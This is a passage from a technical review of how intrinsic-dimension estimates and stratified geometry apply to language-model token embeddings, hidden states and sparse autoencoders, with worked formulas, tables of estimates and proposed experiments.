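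The test would be fairly easy to run on the four original models. Researchers could write pairs of prompts that differ by one synonym, where one of the synonyms is a flagged token, and compare them with control pairs in which neither word is flagged. The control words should match the flagged ones in frequency, part of speech, vector length and distance to their nearest neighbors. Otherwise, a difference could simply reflect that models handle rare words badly.

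Comparing the full next-token probability distributions would be better than comparing sampled answers, because it removes the randomness of sampling. One could measure how much the two distributions differ for each pair, then compare the averages for flagged and control pairs. Longer answers would need a separate analysis, since one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it.

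But replacing a word with a synonym can move the input a long way, since even a token's nearest neighbors can be far from it. A second experiment could test local sensitivity directly by adding small random vectors of a fixed length to each token's embedding and measuring how much the probabilities change. If flagged tokens were more sensitive than other tokens to synonym replacement but not to these small changes, differences in meaning or usage would be a more likely cause than a singular point.

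### Blowing up singular tokens

*TokenBlowUp* (2025) accepts the finding of singular points and argues that context does not necessarily resolve them. It says these points often correspond to words with several meanings. To resolve the singular points, it proposes a blow-up, an operation from algebraic geometry that replaces a point with the set of all directions through it.

In the plane, we can blow up the origin by substituting $y = ux$, where $u$ is the slope of a line through the origin. The crossing lines $y^2 = x^2$ become $u^2 = 1$, two separate lines, one for each slope. The cusp $y^2 = x^3$ becomes $u^2 = x$, a smooth parabola. *TokenBlowUp* interprets the directions at a singular token as its possible meanings. In the "mole" example, the animal line and the spy line would each get their own point.

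The paper proves that the new space is regular, which roughly means that it has no singular points. But blowing up a point in flat space always gives a smooth surrounding space, even though a singular set inside it may remain singular. For instance, $y^2 = x^5$ becomes $u^2 = x^3$, which is still a cusp and needs another blow-up. A vocabulary also has no equation from which to compute the directions of the branches, so we would have to estimate them from scattered tokens, after correctly identifying which tokens are singular.

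*TokenBlowUp* is a theoretical proposal and does not test whether the repair makes a model's answers more stable. Ordinary attention layers already use context, so a useful experiment would compare a repaired model with an unrepaired one of the same size and training.

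## What one intrinsic dimension number can and cannot summarize

Many studies report a single intrinsic dimension for a model's whole vocabulary, or for all the hidden states at one layer. Robinson and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable for token embeddings because local dimension varies between tokens. An estimate has to be a true dimension to support the claim that the embeddings have 25 degrees of freedom, but researchers can still use it to argue that layers with high estimates suit a certain task, as long as repeated measurements give similar values.

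### Averages of mixed dimensions

TwoNN has a maximum likelihood form that replaces the fitted line with a sum. For $N$ points with distance ratios $\mu_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}.$$

On a manifold of dimension $d$, the average of $\log \mu$ is $1/d$. Suppose a share $p_k$ of the points lies on a part of dimension $d_k$, and nearly every point has its two nearest neighbors in its own part. For a large sample,

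$$\frac{1}{\hat d} \approx \sum_k \frac{p_k}{d_k},$$

so the estimate is the harmonic mean of the dimensions. If half the points have dimension 2 and half have dimension 20, it is $1/(0.25 + 0.025)$, or about 3.6. No point has a local dimension near 3.6. The two-dimensional half contributes 91% of the sum, so even raising the other half's dimension from 20 to 200 would only increase the estimate to about 4.0.

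If 60% of the points have dimension 2 and 40% have dimension 20, the estimate is about 3.1. Changing these proportions changes the estimate, even if the dimension of each part stays the same. Two datasets can therefore have different estimates solely because they contain the parts in different proportions. Two layers can also differ for this reason, for example if a tenth of the hidden states move from one part to the other between layers.

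Other summaries of the same mixture give very different numbers. The correlation dimension measures how fast the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows with that distance. The Hausdorff dimension is a standard definition that applies to any set. Schulte and Rügamer note that for a finite union of manifolds, it equals the largest dimension among the manifolds.

| Summary | 50% dimension 2, 50% dimension 20 | 60% dimension 2, 40% dimension 20 |
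|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (TwoNN) | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Arithmetic mean of local dimensions | 11 | 9.2 |
| Correlation dimension at short distances | 2 | 2 |
| Hausdorff dimension | 20 | 20 |

A small group of tokens can greatly affect the harmonic mean of the dimensions across a vocabulary. In the 2024 study of GPT-2, the median dimension was 498 for non-numeric tokens and 15.8 for the 3.4% of tokens that contain a digit. If every token had its group's median dimension, the harmonic mean for the whole vocabulary would be about 245.

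### Radius and sample size

The median local dimension of Llemma 7B's tokens is 4,096 at small radii and 11 at larger ones. The value of 4,096 equals the ambient dimension and probably reflects tied or nearly tied distances. A slope that steep would require a token's hundredth neighbor to be only 0.06% further away than its tenth. The small-radius value therefore gives no information about how many directions the tokens occupy.

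The number of points also affects the radius, because neighbors are farther apart in a smaller sample. Quemy applied TwoNN to random subsets of several vocabularies. The table gives the median of five draws for each subset size.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 161 | 78 | 28 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 334 | 148 | 49 | 15 |
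| GLM-4.7 | 339 | 393 | 161 | 40 |
| Kimi K3 | 47 | 172 | 127 | 39 |

For GLM-4.7, the five samples of 1,000 tokens gave intrinsic dimension estimates from 16 to 4,470. Estimates from vocabularies of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, even with the same estimator and number of neighbors.

### Token embeddings and short rows

*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) estimates a dimension at each token from its five nearest neighbors and takes the harmonic mean of these estimates. The result was 13 to 25 for three older sets of 300-dimensional word vectors and 25 to 122 for the Pythia models, with the highest values in the two largest. The paper defines redundancy as the share of the ambient dimension in excess of the estimate, and this was 94 to 99% for every model except the smallest.

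They also tested 100,000 random points from a 300-dimensional Gaussian and got an intrinsic dimension estimate of 130. By their formula, these points would be 57% redundant, although they vary equally in all 300 directions. The word vectors are clearly more structured than random points, but the redundancy percentages overstate the share of dimensions a model could do without.

Quemy reproduced the Pythia estimates and traced most of their growth to a cluster of unusually short embedding vectors. An ordinary token's two nearest neighbors are often both in this cluster, at nearly the same distance from the token, as with the near-zero vectors described earlier. The ratio of the two distances is then close to 1, which makes the estimate high. In the earlier example with near-zero vectors, the estimate was too low because the fitted line began at the far edge of the cluster, where the volume-versus-radius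 curve is nearly flat.

Quemy removed the shortest 10% of the vectors and, separately, rescaled all vectors to the same length:

| Model | All tokens | Without the shortest 10% | All tokens, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia 410M | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 32 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| Pythia 12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |

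The controls make this explanation convincing. In the four smaller Pythia models, removing a random 10% of tokens slightly raised the estimates. Returning a quarter of the removed short vectors to Pythia 160M raised its estimate from 10 back to 26. Quemy describes the corrected estimates as flat across model sizes, but the two largest models still have estimates of 15 and 17, while the others are near 10.

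In GPT-2, removing the shortest tenth lowered the global estimate only from 15 to 13. But the median of the local estimates, each made from a token's 20 neighbors, fell from 52 to 24, and the share of tokens with estimates above 300 fell from 22% to zero. High values have little influence on a harmonic mean, so the global estimate changed little when they disappeared.

Quemy also ran the released test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. Removing the short vectors lowered the median dimension at small radii from 507 to 41 and raised the median at large radii from 46 to 57. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at three tokens before the removal and at two after it. The short vectors therefore explain the very high small-radius dimensions but not the few rejections, which are about as many as chance would produce at a threshold of 0.001 without correcting for the number of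 tokens tested. However, GPT-2's short vectors mostly belong to common tokens, so removing them discards a real part of its vocabulary.

After the removal, estimates for separate regions of each vocabulary agreed to within about 10%. This is evidence against large differences in dimension between regions. But each region contains up to 800 tokens and its estimate is also a harmonic mean, so dimension could still vary among the tokens within a region.

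Kataiwa and colleagues suggest using intrinsic dimension to choose the rank for LoRA fine-tuning. They applied LoRA to the embedding layer of Pythia 410M at nine ranks from 8 to 128, and performance improved sharply near a rank of 25, their estimate of the dimension. Quemy estimates a dimension of 9.5 for the same model after excluding short vectors. If that is closer to the true dimension, the improvement near 25 needs another explanation. Kataiwa and colleagues' estimate could still be useful for choosing ranks even if it isn't the true dimension, but it would have to predict the best rank in many models, and this experiment covers one.

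### Profiles across layers

Intrinsic dimension estimates for hidden states often rise in the early layers and then fall. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found this mainly in transformers trained on proteins and images (*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, 2023). In three protein models, TwoNN estimates peaked at about 20 to 32 and then settled between 5 and 7.

In the layers with low dimension estimates, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbors shared a distant common ancestor with it, compared with 40% in the last layer. Valeriani and colleagues therefore propose using the dimension profile to choose a layer when no labeled data are available. Their evidence for text was preliminary. The profile of Llama 2 70B had three peaks, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbors at the first minimum between them.

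In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran five models of about 7 billion parameters on 20-token sequences from three collections of text and recorded the last token's hidden state. They estimated intrinsic dimension with Gride, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbors, and chose neighborhood sizes at which the estimates were stable. In four models, the main peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to 23.

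Cheng and colleagues link the peak in intrinsic dimension to the meaning of the text. They found that hidden states became useful for tests of grammar and meaning around the peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues had placed the richest meaning in the valley after it. The dimension estimate alone cannot settle this disagreement, because both interpretations depend on separate tests of what each layer represents.

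If Schulte and Rügamer's theorem applies to these networks, the rising part of the profile cannot be a rise in true dimension. They measured distances in three language models and found that, in the early layers, near and far neighbors moved away from a point by similar amounts. This can raise the TwoNN estimate, which depends on the ratio of the distances to a point's two nearest neighbors. For example, if neighbors at distances 1.0 and 1.2 both move 1.0 further away, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1 and the estimate nearly doubles.

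Schulte and Rügamer also found that the profiles closely resembled the entropy of the hidden states' variance, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. They suggest interpreting the profiles as changes in that spread. That interpretation explains why independently trained models can have similar profiles without similar true dimensions. The peaks can be real and repeatable even if they are not peaks in dimension.

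The choice of words affects the estimates too. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. In ordinary text, nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When both samples had 25 words with 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

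They then took 10,000 hidden states and varied the number of different nouns, $n$. Each noun occurs $10{,}000/n$ times, and its hidden states usually lie close together. A small neighborhood therefore contains one noun in different contexts, while a larger one includes other nouns. For a neighborhood of $k$ points, the change begins at

$$n = \frac{10{,}000}{k},$$

or about 78 nouns when $k=128$. Below this number, adding nouns lowered the estimate, and above it, adding nouns raised the estimate. The change occurred where the formula predicts in all eight models they tested.

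Samples of ordinary text probably mix the two cases, because they contain both common and rare words. A single estimate of intrinsic dimension then averages two different quantities.

Osman and colleagues found the middle-layer peak in both cases, which suggests that the peak doesn't depend on vocabulary. They found a sharper second peak in the last layers only near the transition, and they consider it an artifact.

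In a control that addresses part of this problem, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each text collection before drawing sequences, which kept word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. The middle-layer estimates were much lower for shuffled text. The same words end the sequences equally often in both versions, so the difference must come from the contexts. This is good evidence that the peak depends on how the models process connected text, whether or not the hidden states form a manifold.

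### Prediction without a manifold

Dimension estimates can be useful even if their usual interpretation is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that models whose peak in estimated dimension began earlier were better at predicting text. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports that a layer's estimated dimension corresponded strongly to how well its hidden states predicted people's brain responses to language. Neither finding requires the hidden states to lie on a manifold, and both would remain true if the estimates measured the spread of variance instead.

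A simpler statistic might work equally well for such uses. Entropy follows nearly the same profile as the dimension estimate, so comparing their predictions would show whether nearest-neighbor distances add anything.

Detecting machine-written text is another use that needs only a repeatable statistic. In 2023, Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues built a detector on the observation that machine-written text tends to have a lower estimated dimension than human writing. A detector needs a threshold that separates the two kinds of text, and it should be judged by its error rate on new text. It could still fail on a different mix of text. Osman and colleagues suggest that passages from a specialized field may form tighter clusters than general text, so a threshold set on general writing might not suit technical writing. Validation should therefore cover different subjects, text lengths and language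 models.

### Trajectories of reasoning

Some studies estimate the dimension of the sequence of hidden states that a model produces as it writes an answer. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, often found fewer than ten dimensions in the final layers. *The Geometry of Thought* reported about 20 to 25 for reasoning. The two studies use different procedures, so the lower estimate need not mean that those models reason in fewer dimensions.

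The contrast that Ma and colleagues draw between high-dimensional token embeddings and low-dimensional reasoning depends on the method. They found that the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings was close to the ambient dimension, but Quemy's estimates for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, which both studies include, are 16 and 20 out of 896. Ma and colleagues used a different estimator with 20 neighbors and took an arithmetic mean, which gives high local values far more weight.

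Low dimension alone did not reliably predict how well the models reasoned. Ma and colleagues combined it with two other quantities in a score,

$$H = \frac{V \log D_{\text{vocabulary}}}{e^{0.1\, D_{\text{trajectory}}}},$$

where $V$ measures how widely the hidden states spread. The score's rank correlation with results on each reasoning benchmark was above 0.9. That is a strong predictive result and doesn't require either $D$ to be a true dimension. The explanation that reasoning occurs on a low-dimensional manifold does require one.

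One of their controls, as described, cannot support that explanation. They shuffled the order of the states in each trajectory before recalculating the dimension and $V$, but both formulas ignore order, so the results could not change. Shuffling the words of the prompt and running the model again would test the explanation.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, used the correlation dimension instead. If $C(\varepsilon)$ is the share of pairs of points closer than $\varepsilon$, they look for a range of distances in which

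$$C(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{D}$$

and take $D$ as the dimension. In a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vocabulary had a much lower correlation dimension than random vectors. Hidden states in the first layer resembled random vectors apart from repeated tokens, while those in the last layer had a low-dimensional pattern. Choosing output tokens at random, instead of always taking the most probable one, disrupted that pattern.

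The value of $D$ depended on how Jaca and colleagues measured distance, so they treat it as an indicator of structure and not as a precise dimension. An indicator is enough to compare layers, but not to establish that the vocabulary lies on a low-dimensional manifold. A modest number of nearly identical embeddings could also make $C(\varepsilon)$ grow more slowly at short distances. They describe the last layer as a fractal, a shape whose dimension need not be a whole number, but that description requires a much more reliable value of $D$.

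The correlation dimension has to be repeatable even when it is used only as an indicator. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) estimates it from a model's next-token probabilities as text grows longer. The paper found that earlier settings made the estimate too sensitive to small additions to the text for continuous monitoring, and it defines its own estimate over a stated range of distances.

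### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a global estimate only if the report gives enough detail to separate dimension from scale, composition and sample size:

- The range of radii, or the whole curve of estimates if there is no plateau.
- The distribution of local estimates, including at least the median and quartiles, and the type of mean behind the global number. GPT-2's 15 and its per-token median of 52 lead to very different impressions of the same vocabulary.
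- The number of points, with estimates from random subsets of several sizes. For hidden states, this should include how many different words they come from and how often each occurs.
- A shuffled control that preserves the features suspected of causing the result. Shuffling text before running the model preserves word frequencies. For token embeddings, giving each vector a random direction but its original length would preserve the cluster of short vectors.

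For token embeddings, Quemy also recommends reporting the estimate with and without the shortest tenth of the vectors, or before and after rescaling all vectors to the same length. A large difference means that the short vectors strongly affect the original estimate. For hidden states, Schulte and Rügamer propose that estimates claimed to measure true dimension should at least not rise from one layer to the next. The common nearest-neighbor estimators fail this requirement, and an estimator that met it could still be wrong.

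## What stratification implies for sparse autoencoders and linear features

Much research on the inner workings of language models assumes that a hidden state is a sum of a few directions, each representing one concept. Such sums form a stratified space, which usually has singular points and can vary in dimension. Reports of singular points and varying dimension therefore do not necessarily contradict the assumption.

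### Linear features and how to find them

A feature is something that a model represents, such as the fact that a text is in Hebrew. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, and a hidden state is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i + \text{noise}, \qquad z_i > 0,$$

where $S$ is the active set, the features present at that point in the text. The weight $z_i$ is the feature's intensity. A model can have more features than dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, because only a few features are active at once and their directions can be nearly perpendicular.

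A sparse autoencoder tries to learn these directions from hidden states alone. It computes weights from a hidden state $x$ and then rebuilds the state from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $D$ is a learned direction, and a latent is one such direction together with its weight. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make

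$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

as small as possible on average. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, pushes weights toward zero. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest weights. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every weight below a learned threshold to zero.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for 500 million tokens of text. The hidden states had 4,096 dimensions, and the autoencoders' dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 directions. Most autoencoders used 64, 128 or 256 latents at a time.

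### A union of cones

Suppose a dictionary has $n$ directions and at most $k$ of them can be active at once, with non-negative weights. The possible weighted sums for one active set form a cone. One direction gives a ray, two independent directions give a wedge of a plane, and $m$ independent directions give a cone of dimension $m$. The set of all possible sums is the union of these cones.

To divide this union into strata, we can group the points by active set, so that each stratum contains the sums in which every weight in $S$ is positive. Assume that any $2k$ directions are independent, which is true of almost every dictionary if $2k$ is no larger than the ambient dimension. The strata then meet the earlier definitions:

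- They don't overlap. If two active sets gave the same vector, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. Because those directions are independent, the two sums must have been identical.
- They satisfy the frontier condition. When some of the weights shrink to zero, the point approaches a cone with fewer active directions. The frontier of the stratum for $S$ is therefore the union of the strata for all smaller subsets of $S$.
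- They satisfy Whitney's conditions. Each stratum is flat, so its tangent space is the span of its directions at every point. That span also contains every line from the stratum to its frontier.

If the directions are less independent, the cones can also cross in their interiors. Their union is still a stratified space, but the crossings must be separate strata.

### Two active directions

In the simplest interesting case, the directions are perpendicular, like coordinate axes, and at most two are active at a time. Each pair of directions gives a quarter-plane.

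Three directions give three quarter-planes, which meet like two walls and a floor in the corner of a room. Each axis is the edge of two quarter-planes, so we could flatten the corner into a plane. The space is therefore a two-dimensional topological manifold, creased along the axes.

Four directions give six quarter-planes in four-dimensional space. Each direction pairs with three others, so three quarter-planes meet along each axis, and every point on the axis is singular, like the spine of the three-page book. The origin is singular too. Its link is a graph with four corners, one per axis, and six edges, one per quarter-plane. This graph has $6 - 4 + 1 = 3$ independent loops, whereas the link of an ordinary point on a surface has one.

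If a dictionary has $n$ directions and $k$ are active at a time, each cone of dimension $k-1$ borders $n-k+1$ cones of dimension $k$. This number is 2 only when $n = k+1$. In any larger dictionary, more than two cones meet at each border, which produces singular points. With 32,768 directions and 64 active, 32,705 cones meet at each border, and there are about $10^{200}$ cones of dimension 64.

If every hidden state has exactly two active features, the four-direction example has dimension 2 everywhere, even at its singular points. The dimension varies if some states have fewer active features. For example, if some states have only the first feature active, the local dimension is 1 around those states and 2 inside the quarter-planes. The one-dimensional part dominates at very small radii around those states, as it does at the junction of the room and the corridor.

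At small enough radii, the local dimension equals the number of active features if their weights vary independently. Sparse linear features should therefore produce varying local dimension, so observing it is not evidence against them. Li and Sarwate built a similar assumption into their mixture of dictionaries by letting each expert use a different number of atoms.

The cone picture also predicts that the slope of the volume-versus-radius curve rises as the ball reaches states with more active features. Robinson and colleagues' bundle test is designed to detect such rises, so a valid rejection by that test would be compatible with linear features. However, most of their rejections of the manifold hypothesis came from falls in slope. They also tested token embeddings, while researchers mostly train sparse autoencoders on hidden states. Before applying the cone picture to their results, we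 would have to establish that token embeddings are sparse sums too.

### What would count against linear features

Curved strata would be evidence against independent linear features. If the features' weights varied independently, hidden states with the same active features would form a flat cone, so if those states lie on a curved surface, the weights must depend on one another.

A mismatch between local dimension and the number of active features would also be evidence, but its meaning depends on which is larger. If the dimension is higher and noise doesn't explain the excess, the dictionary is missing something. If the dimension is lower, some weights may vary together or not at all. For example, a feature that is either absent or at full strength adds a point instead of a ray, so it doesn't increase the dimension.

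Bhalla and colleagues describe a more general model, in which a hidden state is a sum of points from a few manifolds. Linear features are the special case in which every manifold is a ray. If two circular features are active at fixed intensity, the possible sums form a two-dimensional torus in a four-dimensional flat space. A sparse autoencoder would typically need four active latents to reconstruct a point on this torus.

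Varying intensity can hide this difference. If a circular feature can be weak or strong, its states fill a flat ring in a plane and have dimension 2, as two linear features would. The character-counting curve that Gurnee and colleagues found is easier to distinguish from linear features because it twists through six dimensions, so varying its intensity gives a curved two-dimensional surface.

### Evidence for curved features

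In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues clustered the directions in sparse autoencoders and found circular features for days of the week and months. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) tested whether such circles affect a model's output by moving hidden states in Mistral-7B around the circles for days and months. The model's probabilities for the names of days and months changed.

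Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for several other concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Colors lay on a bowl-like surface and years along a helix. The researchers used sentence templates that varied mainly in one concept, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. Such templates almost guarantee a low-dimensional arrangement, so the curvature is more informative than the low dimension. Moving a hidden state between the averages for neighboring values changed the model's answers smoothly, which is good evidence that the model uses these arrangements. Bhalla and colleagues leave open whether the arrangements are manifolds in the strict sense.

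Sparse autoencoders are still useful when features are curved, because a dictionary can approximate a curve with short flat pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each respond to a range of character counts, with two active at most counts. Together, the latents closely reconstructed the 150 average hidden states. The reconstructed curve had slight kinks near the latents' directions, where one flat piece meets the next. Those kinks come from the dictionary, so a singularity test on reconstructed states could find joins that the original states don't have.

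The latents in Llama-3.1-8B matched the concepts less neatly. When Bhalla and colleagues selected the most useful latents for each concept one at a time, the explained variance leveled off only after the number of latents far exceeded the dimension of the flat space containing the concept. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. These latents may partly represent how we write years rather than positions on a timeline.

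### Strata that the autoencoder creates

In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim to show directly that autoencoders represent concepts in strata. Their method, SAEMA, adds increasing amounts of noise to hidden states and passes them through a trained autoencoder. It then arranges the latents' weights for a batch of text in a matrix and estimates its rank. Across three small models, the rank varied by 57% to 142% as the noise changed, which they interpreted as movement between strata.

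This is weak evidence, because the rank of a whole batch measures how many directions the batch spans, not the dimension around any point. Noise can activate additional latents and raise the rank even if the original states lie on a single flat plane. The rank estimate also counts the singular values that exceed a millionth of the largest, leaving out the smallest quarter of them. Noise can easily push more values past such a low cutoff, which raises the estimate.

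Any sparse autoencoder would produce strata even from smooth input. *SplInterp* (2025) explains that an autoencoder divides its input space into regions according to which latents are active. In each region, it acts as a linear map plus a constant, with rank equal to the number of active latents. A search for strata in the model therefore has to use the original hidden states.

### Why features split

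Feature splitting occurs when an autoencoder divides one feature among many latents. Suppose a feature's hidden states form a circle around the origin, and only one latent can be active at a time. Each latent has a single direction, which can approximate only the states on a short arc. Reconstructing every state with an error of at most 10% of its length takes 32 directions, and lowering the error to 1% takes 315. If two latents can be active at once, three directions spaced 120° apart can reconstruct every state exactly.

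Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version of this result. Suppose a feature's states have length $t$ and fill at least a patch of a sphere in a $d$-dimensional flat space. If at most $k < d$ latents can be active, the number of directions needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. For $d=20$ and $k=5$, halving the error multiplies this lower bound by eight.

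The theorem doesn't apply to the character-counting curve, which is too thin to fill a patch of a sphere in its six-dimensional space. Covering a curve takes far fewer latents when neighboring latents can be active together. The gap between a smooth curve and a flat piece approximating it shrinks with the square of the piece's length, so halving the error takes only about 1.4 times as many latents. This helps explain why ten latents were enough for 150 character counts.

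The L1 penalty encourages splitting even when enough latents can be active. A vector of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions needs a weight of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. A single latent pointing in the vector's direction needs a weight of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that adding directions can reduce the penalized loss even if the existing ones can already reconstruct the feature exactly. Their proof does not cover TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty.

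Splitting also occurs in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in Mistral-7B that responded to the names of months, and the 12 main contributors accounted for only 28% of the activation. They also trained an autoencoder that represents each feature with a group of directions. Two of its eight groups for months accounted for 67%, although activation was measured slightly differently. In GPT-2, the grouped version was better at predicting members of concept families from a few numbers but had a higher reconstruction error.

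Bhalla and colleagues argue that splitting could explain why autoencoders trained on the same model learn different latents, and why changing a single latent is an unreliable way to steer a model. When they compared different autoencoders, individual directions matched poorly but responses along a particular manifold matched well, which supports their explanation of why the latents differ.

### Whether larger dictionaries waste latents

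The extra latents in a larger dictionary could capture rarer features or divide common ones more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modeled this tradeoff in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assumed that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

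If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because latents accumulate on common features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial features. When the features lay on a circle of fixed radius, larger dictionaries kept dividing the circle into shorter arcs. But when the features' intensity also varied, adding latents stopped helping at about $2d$ latents for a feature in $d$ dimensions, enough for a positive and a negative direction along each axis. A likely reason is that a latent with a simple threshold cannot respond only to a narrow arc when intensity varies. A state of length 2 at 60 degrees from the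 latent's direction produces the same response as a state of length 1 directly along it.

They consider varying intensity more realistic, so this result is the best evidence against runaway splitting. They did not determine which case applies to language models. To estimate $\alpha$ roughly, they measured how often latents fire in two Gemma 2 autoencoders, and the frequencies fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They suggest that $\alpha$ could be 0.5 to 0.7, but their own formula would make $\alpha$ negative, which would favor the harmless case. They also found few nearly parallel latents in these autoencoders, although very fine splitting should produce many. It is still a conjecture that splitting, which is well established, takes over as dictionaries grow.

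### Fixed sparsity and errors near joins

A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents, $k$, for every hidden state, so it fits poorly if local dimension varies. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed this on artificial clusters with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. A TopK autoencoder explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters of higher dimension and reconstructed nearly all of them well.

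A dictionary with a positive and a negative direction along each axis could explain 80% of the variance in a single round Gaussian cluster with $k$ at only about a third of the dimension. So the requirement that $k$ exceed the dimension isn't purely geometric, and the other clusters or the training method must have made the task harder.

Hindupur and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of $k$. The problem has been shown for artificial data and very small models, but only argued for large language models. Reporting reconstruction error separately for different kinds of token is a practical precaution, since a good average could hide large errors where the dimension is high.

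Reconstruction errors near joins are so far only argued. At a join in the union of cones, a feature's weight reaches zero, so the error nearby depends on how the autoencoder treats small weights. With perpendicular directions and no noise:

- A JumpReLU autoencoder with threshold $\theta$ drops any weight below $\theta$. The error grows with distance from the join, then falls to zero once the weight exceeds $\theta$. The errors form a band around the join.
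- An autoencoder with an L1 penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed amount, or to zero if the weight is smaller than that. The error grows away from the join and then levels off, so the join itself has the smallest error.
- A TopK autoencoder makes no error if at most $k$ features are active. If more are active, it drops the weakest ones, and these cause little error near the joins where their weights vanish.

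High error is therefore not a reliable sign of a singular point. Bhalla et al. and Hindupur et al. report errors by concept, not by distance from a join, so these predictions remain untested.

### Probes fitted across strata

A linear probe predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries. Gurnee and colleagues' probe for character count had an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the feature is curved. A successful probe shows that some direction tracks the property, but the model may still represent the property in several dimensions.

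A linear probe can work even when the space has singular points. If the dictionary's directions are linearly independent, some probe $w$ has $w \cdot d_i = 1$ for the chosen feature $i$ and $w \cdot d_j = 0$ for every other feature $j$, so it gives the exact weight of feature $i$ on every stratum. With more features than dimensions, a probe cannot cancel all the other features exactly, so any that are active can cause errors.

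This could matter when a probe's training texts come from only some of the strata. Suppose the texts contain feature A but never feature B, and the two directions have a dot product of 0.2. A probe that points along A measures A's weight correctly on these texts. In a new text with B at a weight of 5 and no A, the probe's output is 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as if A were present at a weight of 1.

Hindupur and colleagues showed a related limitation on artificial data in which no straight boundary could separate some clusters from the rest. On one such cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored at most 0.5 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, compared with 1 on a cluster that a straight boundary could separate. A linear probe would have the same difficulty because it also divides space with a straight boundary.

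Probes in language models may fail more often when applied to a new stratum, but this is a conjecture that no published study appears to have tested. Researchers could test it by training a probe on texts that activate one group of latents and evaluating it on texts that also activate others. They could then compare its errors with those on new texts from the original group to separate the effect of the stratum from ordinary overfitting.

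### A decisive test

The cone picture predicts that local dimension changes when the number of active features changes. To test this, researchers could measure both for the same hidden states. The local dimension would be too hard to estimate accurately with 64 features varying at once, so it would be better to start with controlled texts. For example, some texts could mention a temperature, some an age and some both, with the same final words. The test would have four steps:

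1. Record the hidden state at the last token of each text.
2. Estimate the local dimension from the original hidden states, using the same radii throughout.
3. Record the active latents for each state in several autoencoders trained from different random starting points.
4. Check whether the latents change where the dimension changes, more often than at comparison points with similar density.

The possible results would support different explanations:

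| Dimension | Active latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by one | One more becomes active | A linear feature |
| Stays at one | Change repeatedly, often two at a time | A curved feature split among latents |
| Changes | Stay the same | Structure that the dictionary misses |

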